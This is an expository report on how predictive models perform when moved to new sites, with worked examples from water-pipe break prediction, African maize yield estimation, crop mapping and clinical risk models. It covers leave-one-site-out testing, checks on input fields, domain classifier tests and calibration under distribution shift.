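Laven's thesis uses data on 153,868 breaks across 581,974 pipes, much more than the other studies. The data came from six utilities: Toronto, Peel and Hamilton in Canada, American Water in the United States, Waternet in the Netherlands and Singapore's Public Utilities Board. The model, a set of boosted decision trees, predicts whether a pipe will break at least once in the next five years. Laven fitted it in three ways: to the tested utility's own data, to data from all six utilities, and to data from the other five. The test years always came after the training years.

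On the records as the utilities supplied them, the average AUROC was 0.870 for models fitted to each utility's own data, 0.885 for the pooled model and 0.782 for models trained without that utility's data. Much of the loss in the last group came from differences in record-keeping. Waternet records cast iron as "GG", short for the Dutch *gietijzer grijs*, and American Water records diameters in inches, while the others use millimetres.

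Laven added a preparation step to guess each utility's units from the mean, median and spread of its figures. The step also replaces every material name with four numbers: the average diameter, length and installation year of that utility's pipes with that label, and how often they broke. Different names for cast iron therefore get similar numbers. With this step, the AUROC at unseen utilities rose to 0.863, while the scores of the other two versions barely changed. The 10% of pipes with the highest predicted risk included about 51% of those that later broke, compared with 50% for models fitted to a utility's own data and 58% for the pooled model.

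However, a utility without break records could not get the same result, because the break frequency for each material and the inputs for recent breaks come from the new utility's own earlier records. Laven also designed the preparation step after studying data from all six utilities, so none of them was entirely new to it. An earlier set of models, which predicted breaks one or more years ahead without this step, had a lower AUROC at each utility when Laven left that utility out of the training data.

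### Ranking pipes and predicting the number of breaks

The abstracts of the Norwegian and Xylem studies refer to accuracy without separating how well the models rank pipes from how well they predict break rates, but Laven tested both. The ranking results illustrate that AUROC is of little use for judging a threshold. Laven first applied one risk threshold to all six utilities, set to select about 10% of their combined pipes, and then gave each utility its own threshold, set to select about 10% of that utility's pipes.

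| Utility | AUROC | Breaking pipes caught, common threshold | Breaking pipes caught, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peel | 0.879 | 45% | 69% |
| Waternet | 0.880 | 34% | 44% |
| Hamilton | 0.859 | 36% | 53% |
| American Water | 0.812 | 25% | 39% |
| Toronto | 0.796 | 81% | 34% |
| Singapore | 0.796 | 7% | 34% |

AUROC is the same for Toronto and Singapore, but the common threshold catches 81% of breaking pipes in Toronto and 7% in Singapore. The thesis's other figures imply that this threshold selects about 40% of Toronto's pipes and less than 1% of Singapore's, so Toronto would have to replace about 40% of its network to prevent the breaks it catches.

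To select about 10% of the pipes, the threshold had to be a predicted risk of 20% in Toronto but 2.5% in Singapore. This difference isn't necessarily a calibration error, because Toronto's pipes have more recorded breaks. As with the hospital models, a threshold copied from one city to the other could select far too many pipes or far too few, and a short replacement list would look like evidence that the pipes were in good condition.

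The probabilities also needed correcting before anyone could use them to count breaks. Laven gave the rare breaking pipes extra weight during training, which made the raw probabilities much too high. Laven then replaced each score with the observed break frequency among pipes with similar scores. The measured calibration error fell to zero, but Laven notes that this was expected because the correction and the measurement used the same bins.

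A more informative test compared predicted and actual numbers of breaks over five years, for groups of pipes with the same utility, material and diameter range. The predictions were off by an average of 18 breaks per group, compared with 26 when assuming that the previous five years would repeat themselves. However, Laven used each utility's own records from the two years before the test period to convert probabilities into numbers of breaks. The comparison also excluded groups with less than one break a year, which might be most of the groups at a small utility. The thesis therefore shows that a shared model can predict break numbers after local adjustment, but not that it can do so without that adjustment.

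Without local adjustment, predictions for different utilities would not be comparable, because utilities define breaks and pipes differently. Waternet's break records include repairs to valves and water meters and leaks on customers' property, which most utilities would not count. The average recorded pipe is 24 metres long at Waternet and 135 metres long in Toronto, and a longer pipe has more places to break. A predicted risk of 5% per pipe therefore means many more breaks per kilometre if the utility divides its mains into short pieces.

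### Maize yields in five African countries

Farm models have transferred less well. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, estimated maize yields from satellite images for 6,404 observations, mostly smallholder fields, in Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, Rwanda and Tanzania. The study compared three sets of inputs. The first combined ordinary satellite measurements, such as greenness, with rainfall. The other two were embeddings, lists of numbers that a large pre-trained model produces to summarize an image. One set came from Prithvi-EO, which IBM and NASA trained on satellite images, and the other from a model trained on everyday photographs. Adjei used each set of inputs with three algorithms, making nine models.

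The score was R-squared:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average yield)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average of the test fields scores 0. A negative score means the model's errors are larger than they would be if it always predicted that average.

The nine models scored between 0.17 and 0.30 when Adjei shuffled all the fields together and tested on a random fifth at a time. When trained on four countries and tested on the remaining one, all nine scored between −0.09 and −0.03. The Prithvi-EO embeddings gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary satellite measurements.

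The first set of scores is labeled within-country performance in the paper, but the random split mixes fields from all five countries, so part of a model's score can come from distinguishing the countries. The paper's summary of the data is enough to work out how large that part could be.

| Country | Observations | Average yield (kg/ha) | Difference from overall average | Observations × difference² (billions) |
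|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 1,396 | 3,278 | +509 | 0.36 |
| Malawi | 1,552 | 1,918 | −851 | 1.12 |
| Nigeria | 955 | 1,256 | −1,513 | 2.19 |
| Rwanda | 1,138 | 3,993 | +1,224 | 1.70 |
| Tanzania | 1,363 | 3,255 | +486 | 0.32 |

The last column adds up to about 5.7 billion. The overall standard deviation is 1,825 kg/ha, so the total variation is 6,404 × 1,825², or 21.3 billion. Differences between country averages therefore account for about 27% of the variation in yields. Someone who knew only a field's country, and always predicted that country's average, would score 0.27.

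Five of the nine models scored less than that. The best one, at 0.30, had a root-mean-square error of 1,527 kg/ha, compared with about 1,563 for the five country averages. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models because Adjei fitted them to the logarithm of yield, and converting back tends to give estimates that are too low on average. The models' inputs didn't include a field's country, but rainfall and vegetation can indicate it. A model could therefore score 0.30 with almost no ability to tell a good field from a bad one in the same country, which is what a farm adviser would want it for.

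A model trained without data from Rwanda can underestimate maize yields there. The other four countries average about 2,500 kg/ha, so a prediction close to that average is nearly 1,500 kg/ha too low for a typical Rwandan field. The same kind of prediction would be too high for Nigeria, which averages 1,256 kg/ha while the other countries average about 3,000. Because all of these are ordinary maize yields, an agricultural office with no harvest records of its own would have no reason to doubt the predictions.

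The models had learned something, since their errors were 2% to 5% smaller than those from always predicting the average of the other four countries, but not nearly enough to make up for the wrong overall level.

Adjei attributes the failure mainly to label shift, which fits the finding that Nigeria and Rwanda, whose yields are the most unusual, were the hardest to predict. But label shift also requires that fields with the same yield look alike everywhere, which the study doesn't test. If Rwandan farmers harvest more from equally green fields because of better soil or different varieties, that is concept shift. Adjei suggests adding inputs such as soil fertility and the varieties farmers plant, which would fit concept shift at least as well as label shift.

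The study has other limits. Prithvi-EO was built for a series of images over time, but Adjei gave it a single composite image per season. The Nigerian figures are mostly district statistics, not field measurements, although the scores stayed negative when Adjei left Nigeria out. No model received any local data from the target country, and even a little might have helped. A random sample of 30 Rwandan fields would give the national average to within about 670 kg/ha 95% of the time, which is less than half the error from using the other countries' average.

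### Satellite embeddings and crop maps

Scores in the five African countries were modest to begin with, but a model can also do very well where it was trained and fail completely when moved a much shorter distance. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting AlphaEarth*, tested embeddings from AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that summarizes each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers a year. They used random forests to predict average crop yields in US counties, and compared the embeddings with ordinary satellite and weather measurements as inputs.

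| Crop and test | R² with AlphaEarth embeddings | R² with ordinary measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, left-out combinations of state and year | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Corn, trained in the western Corn Belt, tested in the eastern | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Corn, trained in the eastern Corn Belt, tested in the western | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Soybeans, left-out combinations of state and year | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Soybeans, trained in the eastern Corn Belt, tested in the western | −0.28 | 0.53 |
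| Soybeans, trained in the US, tested in Argentina | −2.13 | 0.27 |

The two kinds of input look interchangeable in the first test, but that test leaves out a state for only some of the years, so the model has usually been trained on the same counties in other years. If the embeddings identify a place, a model can learn what that place normally yields, which doesn't help it predict yields elsewhere. Ma and colleagues suspect something like this is happening. AlphaEarth's training included Wikipedia articles about particular locations and the reconstruction of elevation and gravity, which hardly change from year to year. The first Epic sepsis model seems to have taken a similar shortcut, using doctors' orders rather than geography.

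When the researchers plotted the embeddings of eastern and western counties, the two groups barely overlapped. This warning was visible in the inputs alone, so they could have seen it without any yield data from the target region. But they could not have used the plot to predict how much accuracy they would lose.

Models also performed poorly when moved from large units to small ones. Ma and colleagues fitted models to county averages and applied them to individual fields, which is roughly what a farm does when it uses a model built on government statistics. For winter wheat, models using the embeddings scored −0.18 and those using ordinary measurements scored 0.20. County averages can hide the differences between fields that a farmer cares about.

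Crop maps, which show what is growing where, depend on similar transfers. Tong and Wang (2025), in *Invariant Features for Global Crop Type Classification*, collected about 300,000 labelled locations in eight countries and tested models across countries, continents and hemispheres. A small network that processed colour and time together outperformed embeddings from large pre-trained models in every test. When the training data lacked variety, stretching, shifting and brightening it to imitate different growing seasons and conditions added another 7% in accuracy. Like the yield results, this suggests that a larger or more general model is not necessarily easier to transfer.

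Whether to import a crop map model depends partly on how many local labels are available. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Time-series Generation, Model Selection to Transfer Learning*, compared local training with imported models at five sites in the US and Serbia. With roughly 3,000 labelled samples per crop class, in an area about 180 kilometres across, training a new model locally was usually more accurate. With far fewer samples, local training became unstable and an imported model was a reasonable alternative. An imported model used unchanged could do well if the two regions were similar. Fine-tuning, which means training an imported model a little further on local examples, remained reliable even between very different regions, but it needs some local labels.

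### Matching the test to the move

In the studies by Laven, Adjei, and Ma and colleagues, scores fell as the test came closer to a real transfer. The drop is especially clear in Laven's earlier models because the data came from the same six utilities each time. With a random split, the average AUROC was 0.876. It fell to 0.850 when all the test data came from later years than the training data, and to 0.810 when they also came from a utility that was not in the training data. Only the last figure is relevant to a utility considering importing the model.

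The usual way to get such a figure is leave-one-site-out testing. The developers fit the model to data from all but one site, test it on the site they left out, and repeat this for every site. They also have to keep the left-out site's data out of earlier steps, such as choosing the inputs. What counts as a site depends on where the model will be used. A random split of milking records would put a cow's Monday milking in the training data and her Tuesday milking in the test data, so a mastitis model could score well by recognizing the cow. Leaving out whole cows tests the model for new animals on the same farm. A farmer who wants to buy the model needs a test that leaves out whole farms. If the farmer's sensors come from a manufacturer that none of the training farms used, the test should also leave out all the farms that use one manufacturer's sensors.

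In *Leveraging Transfer Learning in LSTM Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Burst Detection*, Glynis, Kapelan and colleagues (2023) reused parts of a burst detection model when a water network gained new sensors, then trained it further. In tests on real bursts in ten UK districts, up to 98.1% of alarms were correct. This result is useful for a utility adding sensors, but it isn't evidence that the model would work at another utility.

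Leave-one-site-out results are also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Adjei had 6,404 observations but from only five countries, which allowed five tests of a move to a new country. The standard deviation of R-squared across countries ranged from 0.32 to 0.70, depending on the model, far larger than any difference between the models. An average over five or six sites can hide the result for the site most like the target operator, so developers should publish the result for each site.

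The sites also need to include some that resemble the target. Laven describes all six utilities as global leaders in managing their networks, so the sample includes nothing like a village water company. In Tong and Wang's data, 80% of the samples come from the US and France and none from Africa. The researchers also discarded everything within 30 metres of the edge of a mapped crop area, to avoid mislabelled locations. This would have removed any isolated field less than 60 metres wide, a common size on small farms.

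## Choosing which model to import and checking its inputs

A small operator will rarely find a published test on a site like its own, so it has to base its first decisions on indirect evidence. It needs a cheaper way of making the same estimates, as a baseline for the imported model to beat. It then has to choose between candidate models and make sure that its records mean the same as the source operator's.

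### The baseline an imported model has to beat

The baseline can be current practice, a local average or a simple model fitted to local data. *A Small Dataset May Go a Long Way* (Störrle and Hort, 2025) compared several of these options for predicting the length of operations at LMU University Hospital in Munich, using about a year of records. Staff planned the durations by hand, and more than 60% of operations deviated from the plan by over 20%. The researchers grouped more than 11,000 different free-text descriptions by similar procedure and predicted the average duration for each group. Simple methods like this one cut the average deviation by 18 percentage points. Random forests and boosted trees were only marginally better.

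The dataset was small by the standards of the field, but it contained 16,576 operations from one of Germany's largest university hospitals. Results were less reliable for clusters with fewer than 50 cases, and Störrle and Hort write that they can't know whether smaller hospitals would benefit as much. They also removed unusually short and long operations before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test left out some of the operations that are hardest to plan.

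A small hospital can still copy the idea, because every operation produces an outcome on the same day. If the duration of one type of operation has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the average of 25 past cases has a standard error of 6 minutes. A hospital might do 25 hip replacements in a few months, but the 20-bed hospital would need more than a year to see 25 cases of sepsis.

For a rare outcome, the simplest local average is a single rate. The 20-bed hospital, with 20 cases in 400 admissions, could give every patient a risk of 5%. An imported model can predict less accurately than this constant rate. In the earlier example, where the outcome rate fell from 20% to 5%, the model gave a risk of 30% to patients with the pattern of signs and about 19% to everyone else, but the real risks were 8.3% and 4.7%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability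 and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The imported model's score is 0.070, compared with 0.048 for the constant 5%.

However, a nurse can't use a constant prediction to decide whom to check first. If the hospital wants the model for alerts, it should compare the model with whatever staff use now, such as a paper early-warning score.

### Choosing between source operators

One good external validation is weak evidence for a model, because the result depends heavily on the site. In *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome*, de Winkel, Maas and colleagues (2024) studied a model that predicts recovery after a burst brain aneurysm. In leave-one-site-out tests on data from 14 studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 and the calibration intercept from −1.40 to 0.75. A developer with access to only one of these studies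 could have reported discrimination anywhere from near chance to good, depending on the study.

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tests a simple rule, which is to choose the model from the source whose outcome rate is closest to the local rate. The researchers had data on patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver and who had surgery at one of six academic hospitals. They fitted models at each hospital to predict recurrence within five years and tested them at the others. The table shows the five hospitals with patients who had surgery without chemotherapy afterwards.

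| Hospital | Patients | No recurrence after five years | Average number of liver tumours | Cancer cells at the cut edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 157 | 22% | 2.9 | 13% |
| Yokohama | 117 | 24% | 5.1 | 35% |
| Rotterdam | 1,058 | 25% | 2.9 | 16% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 225 | 54% | 2.1 | 24% |
| Graz | 165 | 62% | 1.1 | 0% |

Models from Johns Hopkins had an average calibration error below 10 percentage points in Yokohama and Rotterdam, but nearly 35 points in Graz. For every target hospital in the table, the source with the closest outcome rate gave the lowest or second-lowest calibration error. The difference in outcome rates correlated with calibration error at 0.80, and at 0.74 among patients who also had chemotherapy. A more elaborate measure of similarity, which requires every patient's data from both hospitals, gave correlations of 0.61 and 0.74.

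Much of this result follows from the difference in outcome rates. About 78% of the Johns Hopkins patients had a recurrence, compared with 38% in Graz, so a model that carried the first rate over would predict 40 points too high on average. Adjusting the model's overall level could remove much of that error. The rule therefore matters most to an operator that knows its own outcome rate but has too little data to adjust a model. Even that rate may be uncertain. One year of records shows the 20-bed hospital only that its sepsis rate is probably between 3% and 8%, which is enough to rule out a source with a rate of 20% but not to choose between sources with 4% and 7%.

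A similar outcome rate also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Graz was the closest match for the Cleveland Clinic, and its model was reasonably well calibrated there, but nearly all its predictions lay between 20% and 45%. A doctor who offers chemotherapy at any risk above 15% would have treated everyone, with or without the model. The table suggests that the narrow range came from the mix of patients in Graz. Nearly all of them had a single liver tumour and none had cancer cells at the cut edge, so their data held little or no information about how much these factors matter. In Cleveland, 24% of patients had cancer cells at the edge. An operator should therefore compare the main inputs as well as the outcome rate, and look for values that are common locally but rare or absent at the source. If no single source is a good match, a model fitted to pooled data from several operators is usually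 safer, as with the Norwegian pipe models.

Some published models are incomplete. *External validation of existing dementia prediction models on observational health data* notes that if a paper reports only the weights of the inputs, without a baseline risk, readers can rank patients but not calculate anyone's risk. The researchers also ran published models on the databases they came from, because a score much lower than the original could mean that the paper had described the model poorly. A small operator can do a simpler version of this check by asking the source operator for 20 invented cases with the predictions the model should give, entering the cases into its own installation and seeing whether the results match.

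### Checking each field

The operator should next write down what each input means at both sites. Gross errors, such as a body temperature of 98 degrees Celsius, are easy to find. The table gives examples for the hospital, the utility and the farm of errors that leave every value looking plausible.

| What to compare | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| Units | The utility records pressure in metres of water and the model expects pounds per square inch, so a normal 40 metres (57 psi) becomes a low 40 psi. |
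| Codes | A zero for "diabetes" means "no" at the source hospital and "nobody asked" at the local one. |
| Timing | The source hospital dates a blood test by when a nurse drew the blood, the local one by when the laboratory released the result. |
| Sensor type | The farm's conductivity sensor reads 5% lower than the source farms' sensors. |
| Missing values | The software replaces an empty field with a normal value. |
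| Outcome definition | The source farms counted cows with bacteria in their milk, while the local farm counts cows that received treatment. |

A change of equipment alone can make a model perform much worse. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021) tested models that find dividing cells in microscope images of tissue. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.68 on images from the scanner used in training and 0.36 on images from other scanners.

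Some fields can't be matched at all. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, moved models between two widely used collections of intensive care records and reviewed the tables, definitions and units by hand. Pike had to drop ventilation status because the second collection had no comparable definition of when ventilation starts and ends. Pike also had to drop the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of consciousness, partly because the databases differed in how they handled responses that staff could not assess. A small hospital should expect similar gaps, and if the model depends on a missing field, the hospital needs a version fitted without that field.

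When two sites measure the same thing on different scales, an analyst can align the distributions by converting each local value to the source's value at the same percentile. *STREAM*, a system for tracking the condition of intensive care patients, needed this step to work on a second database. The method is risky without other evidence of a measurement difference, because it also erases real differences. If the local patients have higher heart rates because they are sicker, alignment makes their heart rates look like those of the source's patients.

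### A missing test recorded as normal

A published model for deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot in a leg vein, shows how a silently filled field can affect a prediction. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015) fitted it to data from 1,295 patients to illustrate the methods in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*. The log-odds of a clot start at −5.02 and rise by 0.71 for a man, by 0.67 if the leg has not been injured, by 1.15 if one calf is at least 3 centimetres thicker than the other, and by 2.43 if the D-dimer, a blood test for fragments of dissolved clots, is abnormal. Four more inputs each add between 0.42 and 0.76.

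Suppose a man comes to a small clinic with a swollen calf and no leg injury. His D-dimer would be abnormal if tested, but the clinic doesn't do the test, so the software fills in a value for the missing result.

| D-dimer value in the model | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal (the true value) | −0.06 | 48.5% |
| Average of the source patients, 69% of whom had an abnormal result | −0.81 | 30.7% |
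| Normal | −2.49 | 7.7% |

The 7.7% figure doesn't look wrong. The clinic's other patients would have higher and lower predicted risks, in a sensible order, because the remaining seven inputs still work. But no patient's predicted risk could exceed about 27%.

Filling in a missing input with the source's average keeps the overall level of predicted risk roughly right if the local patients are similar, but patients with normal and abnormal results then get the same prediction. The inserted value often comes from the model's preprocessing, the steps that prepare raw data. *Interpretable machine learning models using early dynamic clinical features*, a study of septic shock, fitted its preprocessing on source data and applied it unchanged to records from other hospitals. This is a fair test of a model as delivered, but an operator needs to know which values the preprocessing inserts.

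Two checks would expose the error before anyone uses the model. The first is to count how often each field is empty in the raw local records and how often each value occurs after preprocessing. A D-dimer that is abnormal in 69% of source patients and 0% of local ones is hard to overlook. The second, used by Debray and colleagues, is to compare the average and standard deviation of the model's log-odds at the two sites, which requires only two numbers from the source operator. Their source patients had an average of −1.72. The clinic's average would be about −3.40 if its patients were identical except that all had "normal" D-dimers.

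When an important field is missing, the safest option is for the software to give no prediction. The next best option is to use a second version of the model that the source operator has fitted without that field.

### When measurement habits become predictors

How often staff take a measurement can reveal that they are worried, as can the test orders described earlier. A model can therefore learn that frequent blood pressure readings predict death, even if the readings are normal.

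Pike measured how well such information transfers, using models that predicted death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours in intensive care. Pike trained the models on 7,762 patients from one US hospital (the MIMIC-III database). They were then tested on 21,682 later patients from the same hospital (MIMIC-IV) and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals (eICU). The first version used mainly each patient's latest values. The second added trends and variability, and the third added how often and when staff took measurements.

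The main score was log loss (lower is better), the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what actually happened.

| Change in log loss | Later patients, same hospital | Other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Adding trends and variability | −0.0136 | −0.0145 |
| Adding measurement patterns | −0.0056 | +0.0011 |

Trends helped as much at other hospitals as where the model was trained. Measurement patterns helped where the model was trained but gave no clear benefit at other hospitals, where the 95% confidence interval for the change in log loss was −0.0009 to +0.0036. When Pike weighted all hospitals equally, regardless of size, the patterns made predictions slightly worse, raising log loss by 0.0034 (0.0004 to 0.0064). These changes are small relative to a log loss of about 0.29, and the AUROC barely moved, from 0.819 to 0.818.

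Using measurement patterns did more harm when records were incomplete. Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements from the eICU records and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Deleting the recent data raised the log loss by 0.007 for the model with trends and by 0.032 for the model that also used measurement patterns. A small hospital whose monitors stop sending data overnight could have a similar problem, although real gaps may differ from Pike's simulated ones.

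When Pike trained the models on eICU, measurement patterns improved predictions at eICU hospitals left out of training and at the MIMIC hospital, even with a training set of only 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals with different habits matters more than the number of patients, but other differences between the databases could also explain the result. A small operator should therefore ask whether a model uses the timing or frequency of measurements and, if it does and was trained at a single site, request a version that doesn't.

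### Testing whether source and local records look alike

Checking fields one at a time can miss unusual combinations, such as young patients with diseases typical of old age. A domain classifier test compares all the inputs together. Debray and colleagues call their version a membership model.

1. Put source and local records in one table, with only the inputs that the imported model uses. Leave out record numbers, dates and site codes, which would give the answer away.
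2. Add a column that is 1 for source rows and 0 for local rows.
3. Fit a classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict this column from the others, using part of the rows.
4. Calculate its AUROC on the remaining rows. A value near 0.5 means that it can't tell the two groups apart, and a value near 1 means that they hardly overlap.
5. Find the inputs that contribute most to the classifier's predictions and compare their values at the two sites. Correct any errors and repeat the test.

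The last step is often the most useful. An AUROC of 0.99 that depends almost entirely on one laboratory value probably indicates a unit error. If correcting the units lowers the AUROC to 0.65 and age becomes the leading input, the remaining difference is probably real.

The test is less sensitive with small samples. With 100 local rows held out and many source rows, chance alone can produce an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56, though the test can still detect larger differences. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) cut the training data for such a classifier to 1% of the original amount. With 100 test images, the classifier detected a difference in the quality of retinal photographs 72% of the time. Two other kinds of test detected it 14% and 3% of the time.

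A high AUROC doesn't mean the imported model will fail. Debray and colleagues compared their source patients with three other groups and got AUROCs of 0.56, 0.71 and 0.68, but the thrombosis model performed adequately in all three. De Winkel and colleagues could tell some studies apart from the rest moderately well, including both the one where their model ranked patients worst and the one where it ranked them best. In *Learning domain-invariant classifiers for infant cry sounds* (2023), by contrast, a classifier could accurately identify the hospital where a baby's cry was recorded, and models trained at one hospital did worse at a second hospital than models trained at the second hospital.

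A low AUROC doesn't prove safety either. The group with an AUROC of 0.56 had almost the same average log-odds as the source patients, so the model should have predicted clots in roughly 22% of them, as at the source, but only 16% had one. The AUROC was this low even though the researchers included the outcome among the classifier's inputs. A site without recorded outcomes can't do that, so its test can't detect concept shift.

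Other methods try to tell whether a difference is harmful. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains new classifiers to agree with the imported model on source data and disagree with it on local cases. If the classifiers disagree with the model unusually often on the local cases, the source data are not enough to determine the right predictions for those cases. The test needs only a few local cases and no outcomes, but it is designed only for changes in the inputs.

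An operator that can obtain some outcomes can test a model on the local cases that look least like the source data. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (2020) measured models' accuracy on the 100 most unusual cases after a hospital changed its records system. The change harmed logistic regression most at predicting death, but it did not harm the neural network GRU-D on any of the yes-or-no tasks. Because the same change can affect models differently, a domain classifier test can't replace a test of the particular model.

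### When the source operator can share only summary statistics

Privacy rules and commercial interests often prevent a source operator from sharing patient records. The local operator can still compare its averages, percentages and shares of missing values with those in a published table, but it can't train a domain classifier. It can also send its summary statistics to the source operator, which has both records and outcomes.

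In *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, El-Hay and Yanover (2022) proposed a way to estimate a model's performance on local patients from summary statistics about them. The source operator weights its own patients so that their statistics match the local ones. If 20% of source patients and 60% of local patients are over 65, and age is the only difference, each older source patient gets a weight of 3 and each younger one gets a weight of 0.5. The source operator then calculates the model's AUROC and Brier score on the weighted patients.

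The method worked well in a test on five large US databases. In *Extensive benchmarking of a method that estimates external model performance*, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2025) report that 95% of the estimated AUROCs were within 0.03 of the true value.

Estimating a model's performance from summary statistics of external data can fail if the statistics leave out an important difference or if the source has too few patients like those in the external data. In an earlier test, El-Hay, Reps and Yanover (2023), in *Estimating model performance on external data sources from their summary statistics*, used one database in which 0.7% of people were 65 or over and another in which 97.2% were. Matching the second would mean counting each older person in the first about 139 times. Their software checks for such mismatches and gives no estimate when it finds one. When only age and sex were matched, some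 estimates were further from the model's actual AUROC on the external data than its original AUROC was.

The smallest of the five databases had about 206,000 people, so these results don't show how well the method works with a small hospital's statistics. The method normally uses separate statistics for patients with and without the outcome, which are unreliable when few patients have the outcome. If 10 of a hospital's 20 septic patients had a fever, the true share could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The hospital could send statistics for all its patients together, but the estimate would reflect only differences in the mix of patients and miss any difference in how signs such as fever relate to sepsis.

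## What confidence scores show before local outcomes are known

Before a new site has recorded any outcomes, it can also use the model's own probabilities as evidence. A model that sorts cases into classes usually gives each class a probability, and researchers call the largest of these the model's confidence. If a model gives a patient a 5% risk of sepsis, it predicts "no sepsis" with a confidence of 95%. When a model starts making more mistakes, its average confidence often falls much less than its accuracy, and sometimes doesn't fall at all. A hospital that waits for average confidence to drop before calling the vendor may therefore miss the problem.

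### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident even on familiar data, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling. A network that distinguishes K classes computes a score for each one, called a logit and written z. It then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

T is the temperature, which is 1 in an unadjusted network. With logits of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and a temperature of 2 gives 63%, 23% and 14%. A temperature below 1 makes the network more confident. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class stays the same. Developers choose T using labelled cases kept out of training, normally by minimizing log loss.

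Temperature scaling is hard to apply at a new site because T depends on the errors in those labelled cases. With two classes, the method divides the log-odds by T. Suppose that predictions with 95% confidence are right 95% of the time at the source, so the best temperature is 1. If the same predictions are right only 60% of the time at the target, the temperature there should be about 7.3, but there is no way to estimate that value from the source data.

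A single temperature can't correct every kind of error, even when it is fitted to the right labels. Temperature scaling moves all predicted risks either towards 50% or away from it, but in the earlier example, where the outcome rate fell from 20% to 5%, all the risks needed to come down. A predicted risk of 30% should have been 8.3%. A temperature of 0.35 would make that correction, but it would also raise a predicted risk of 80% to 98%, when the real risk was 46%.

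### Source calibration on new images

Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, measured how badly calibration can fail when only the source of the images changes. For each of 15 pre-trained networks, they trained a simple classifier to recognize five types of white blood cell from the network's image embeddings. The training images came from one public collection of 10,298 cells, and the test images came from three others made with different equipment, including a smartphone attached to a microscope.

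| Images and correction | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Source images | 0.004 |
| Other collections, no correction | 0.348 |
| Other collections, temperature fitted at the source | 0.315 |
| Other collections, image features re-centred without labels, and source temperature | 0.254 |
| Other collections, temperature fitted with their own labels | 0.070 |

The source temperature was close to 1 because the classifiers were already well calibrated on source images, so it could hardly change the confidence scores on other images. The source figure may be slightly too favorable because the researchers split those images without knowing which came from the same patient, but that can't explain a gap this large.

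On one collection, a network built to classify blood cells labelled 57% of lymphocytes as neutrophils and only 16% correctly. These mistakes would have been easy to overlook, because the laboratory would have seen a high neutrophil count, which is common in patients with an infection.

Confidence did not help in choosing between the networks either. On the collection that differed most from the source, the rank correlation between a network's average confidence and its real performance was 0.04. On the others it averaged −0.16. Another label-free statistic, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its predictions over the cell types, identified the best network when the test had equal numbers of each type. But when Sharma and Tapadiva changed the mix to resemble real blood, where neutrophils predominate, the network chosen by this statistic scored 0.29 lower on F1 than the best one.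 The network chosen by accuracy on source images scored only 0.15 lower. Choosing by the statistic favors networks with varied predictions, but a good classifier should predict mostly neutrophils when most of the cells are neutrophils.

Calibrating on source data can also make matters worse. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to detect pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). They used 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, for training and about 1,800 from MIMIC-CXR, another hospital system's collection, for testing. AUROCs were 7 to 13 percentage points lower on MIMIC-CXR. They fitted a calibration temperature for each network and condition on CheXpert and applied it unchanged to MIMIC-CXR.

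| Network and condition | Temperature | ECE before and after scaling | Average confidence in wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.81 | 0.022, 0.028 | 83%, 86% |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.75 | 0.181, 0.181 | 72%, 76% |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.82 | 0.049, 0.046 | 79%, 82% |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.76 | 0.100, 0.105 | 70%, 74% |

The four increases in the last column are less independent than they look. All four temperatures came out below 1, which raises confidence in every two-class prediction, right or wrong, so confidence in wrong answers had to rise. The study adds that the source data indicated a need for more confidence when the new hospital's data did not. The networks had seemed underconfident on the CheXpert validation set, which contained only 202 images.

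The same study suggests why a network can be confident and wrong. The researchers made heat maps of the image areas that most influenced DenseNet-121's confident predictions of pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The influence was concentrated in the upper right lung in 15 of 18 correct predictions and in all eight false alarms. In the CheXpert patients, pneumothorax may often have followed the insertion of a catheter on the right side. If the network had learned to associate signs in that area with pneumothorax, those signs would raise its confidence at any hospital, whether or not the patient had the condition. The maps cover few cases and don't prove this explanation.

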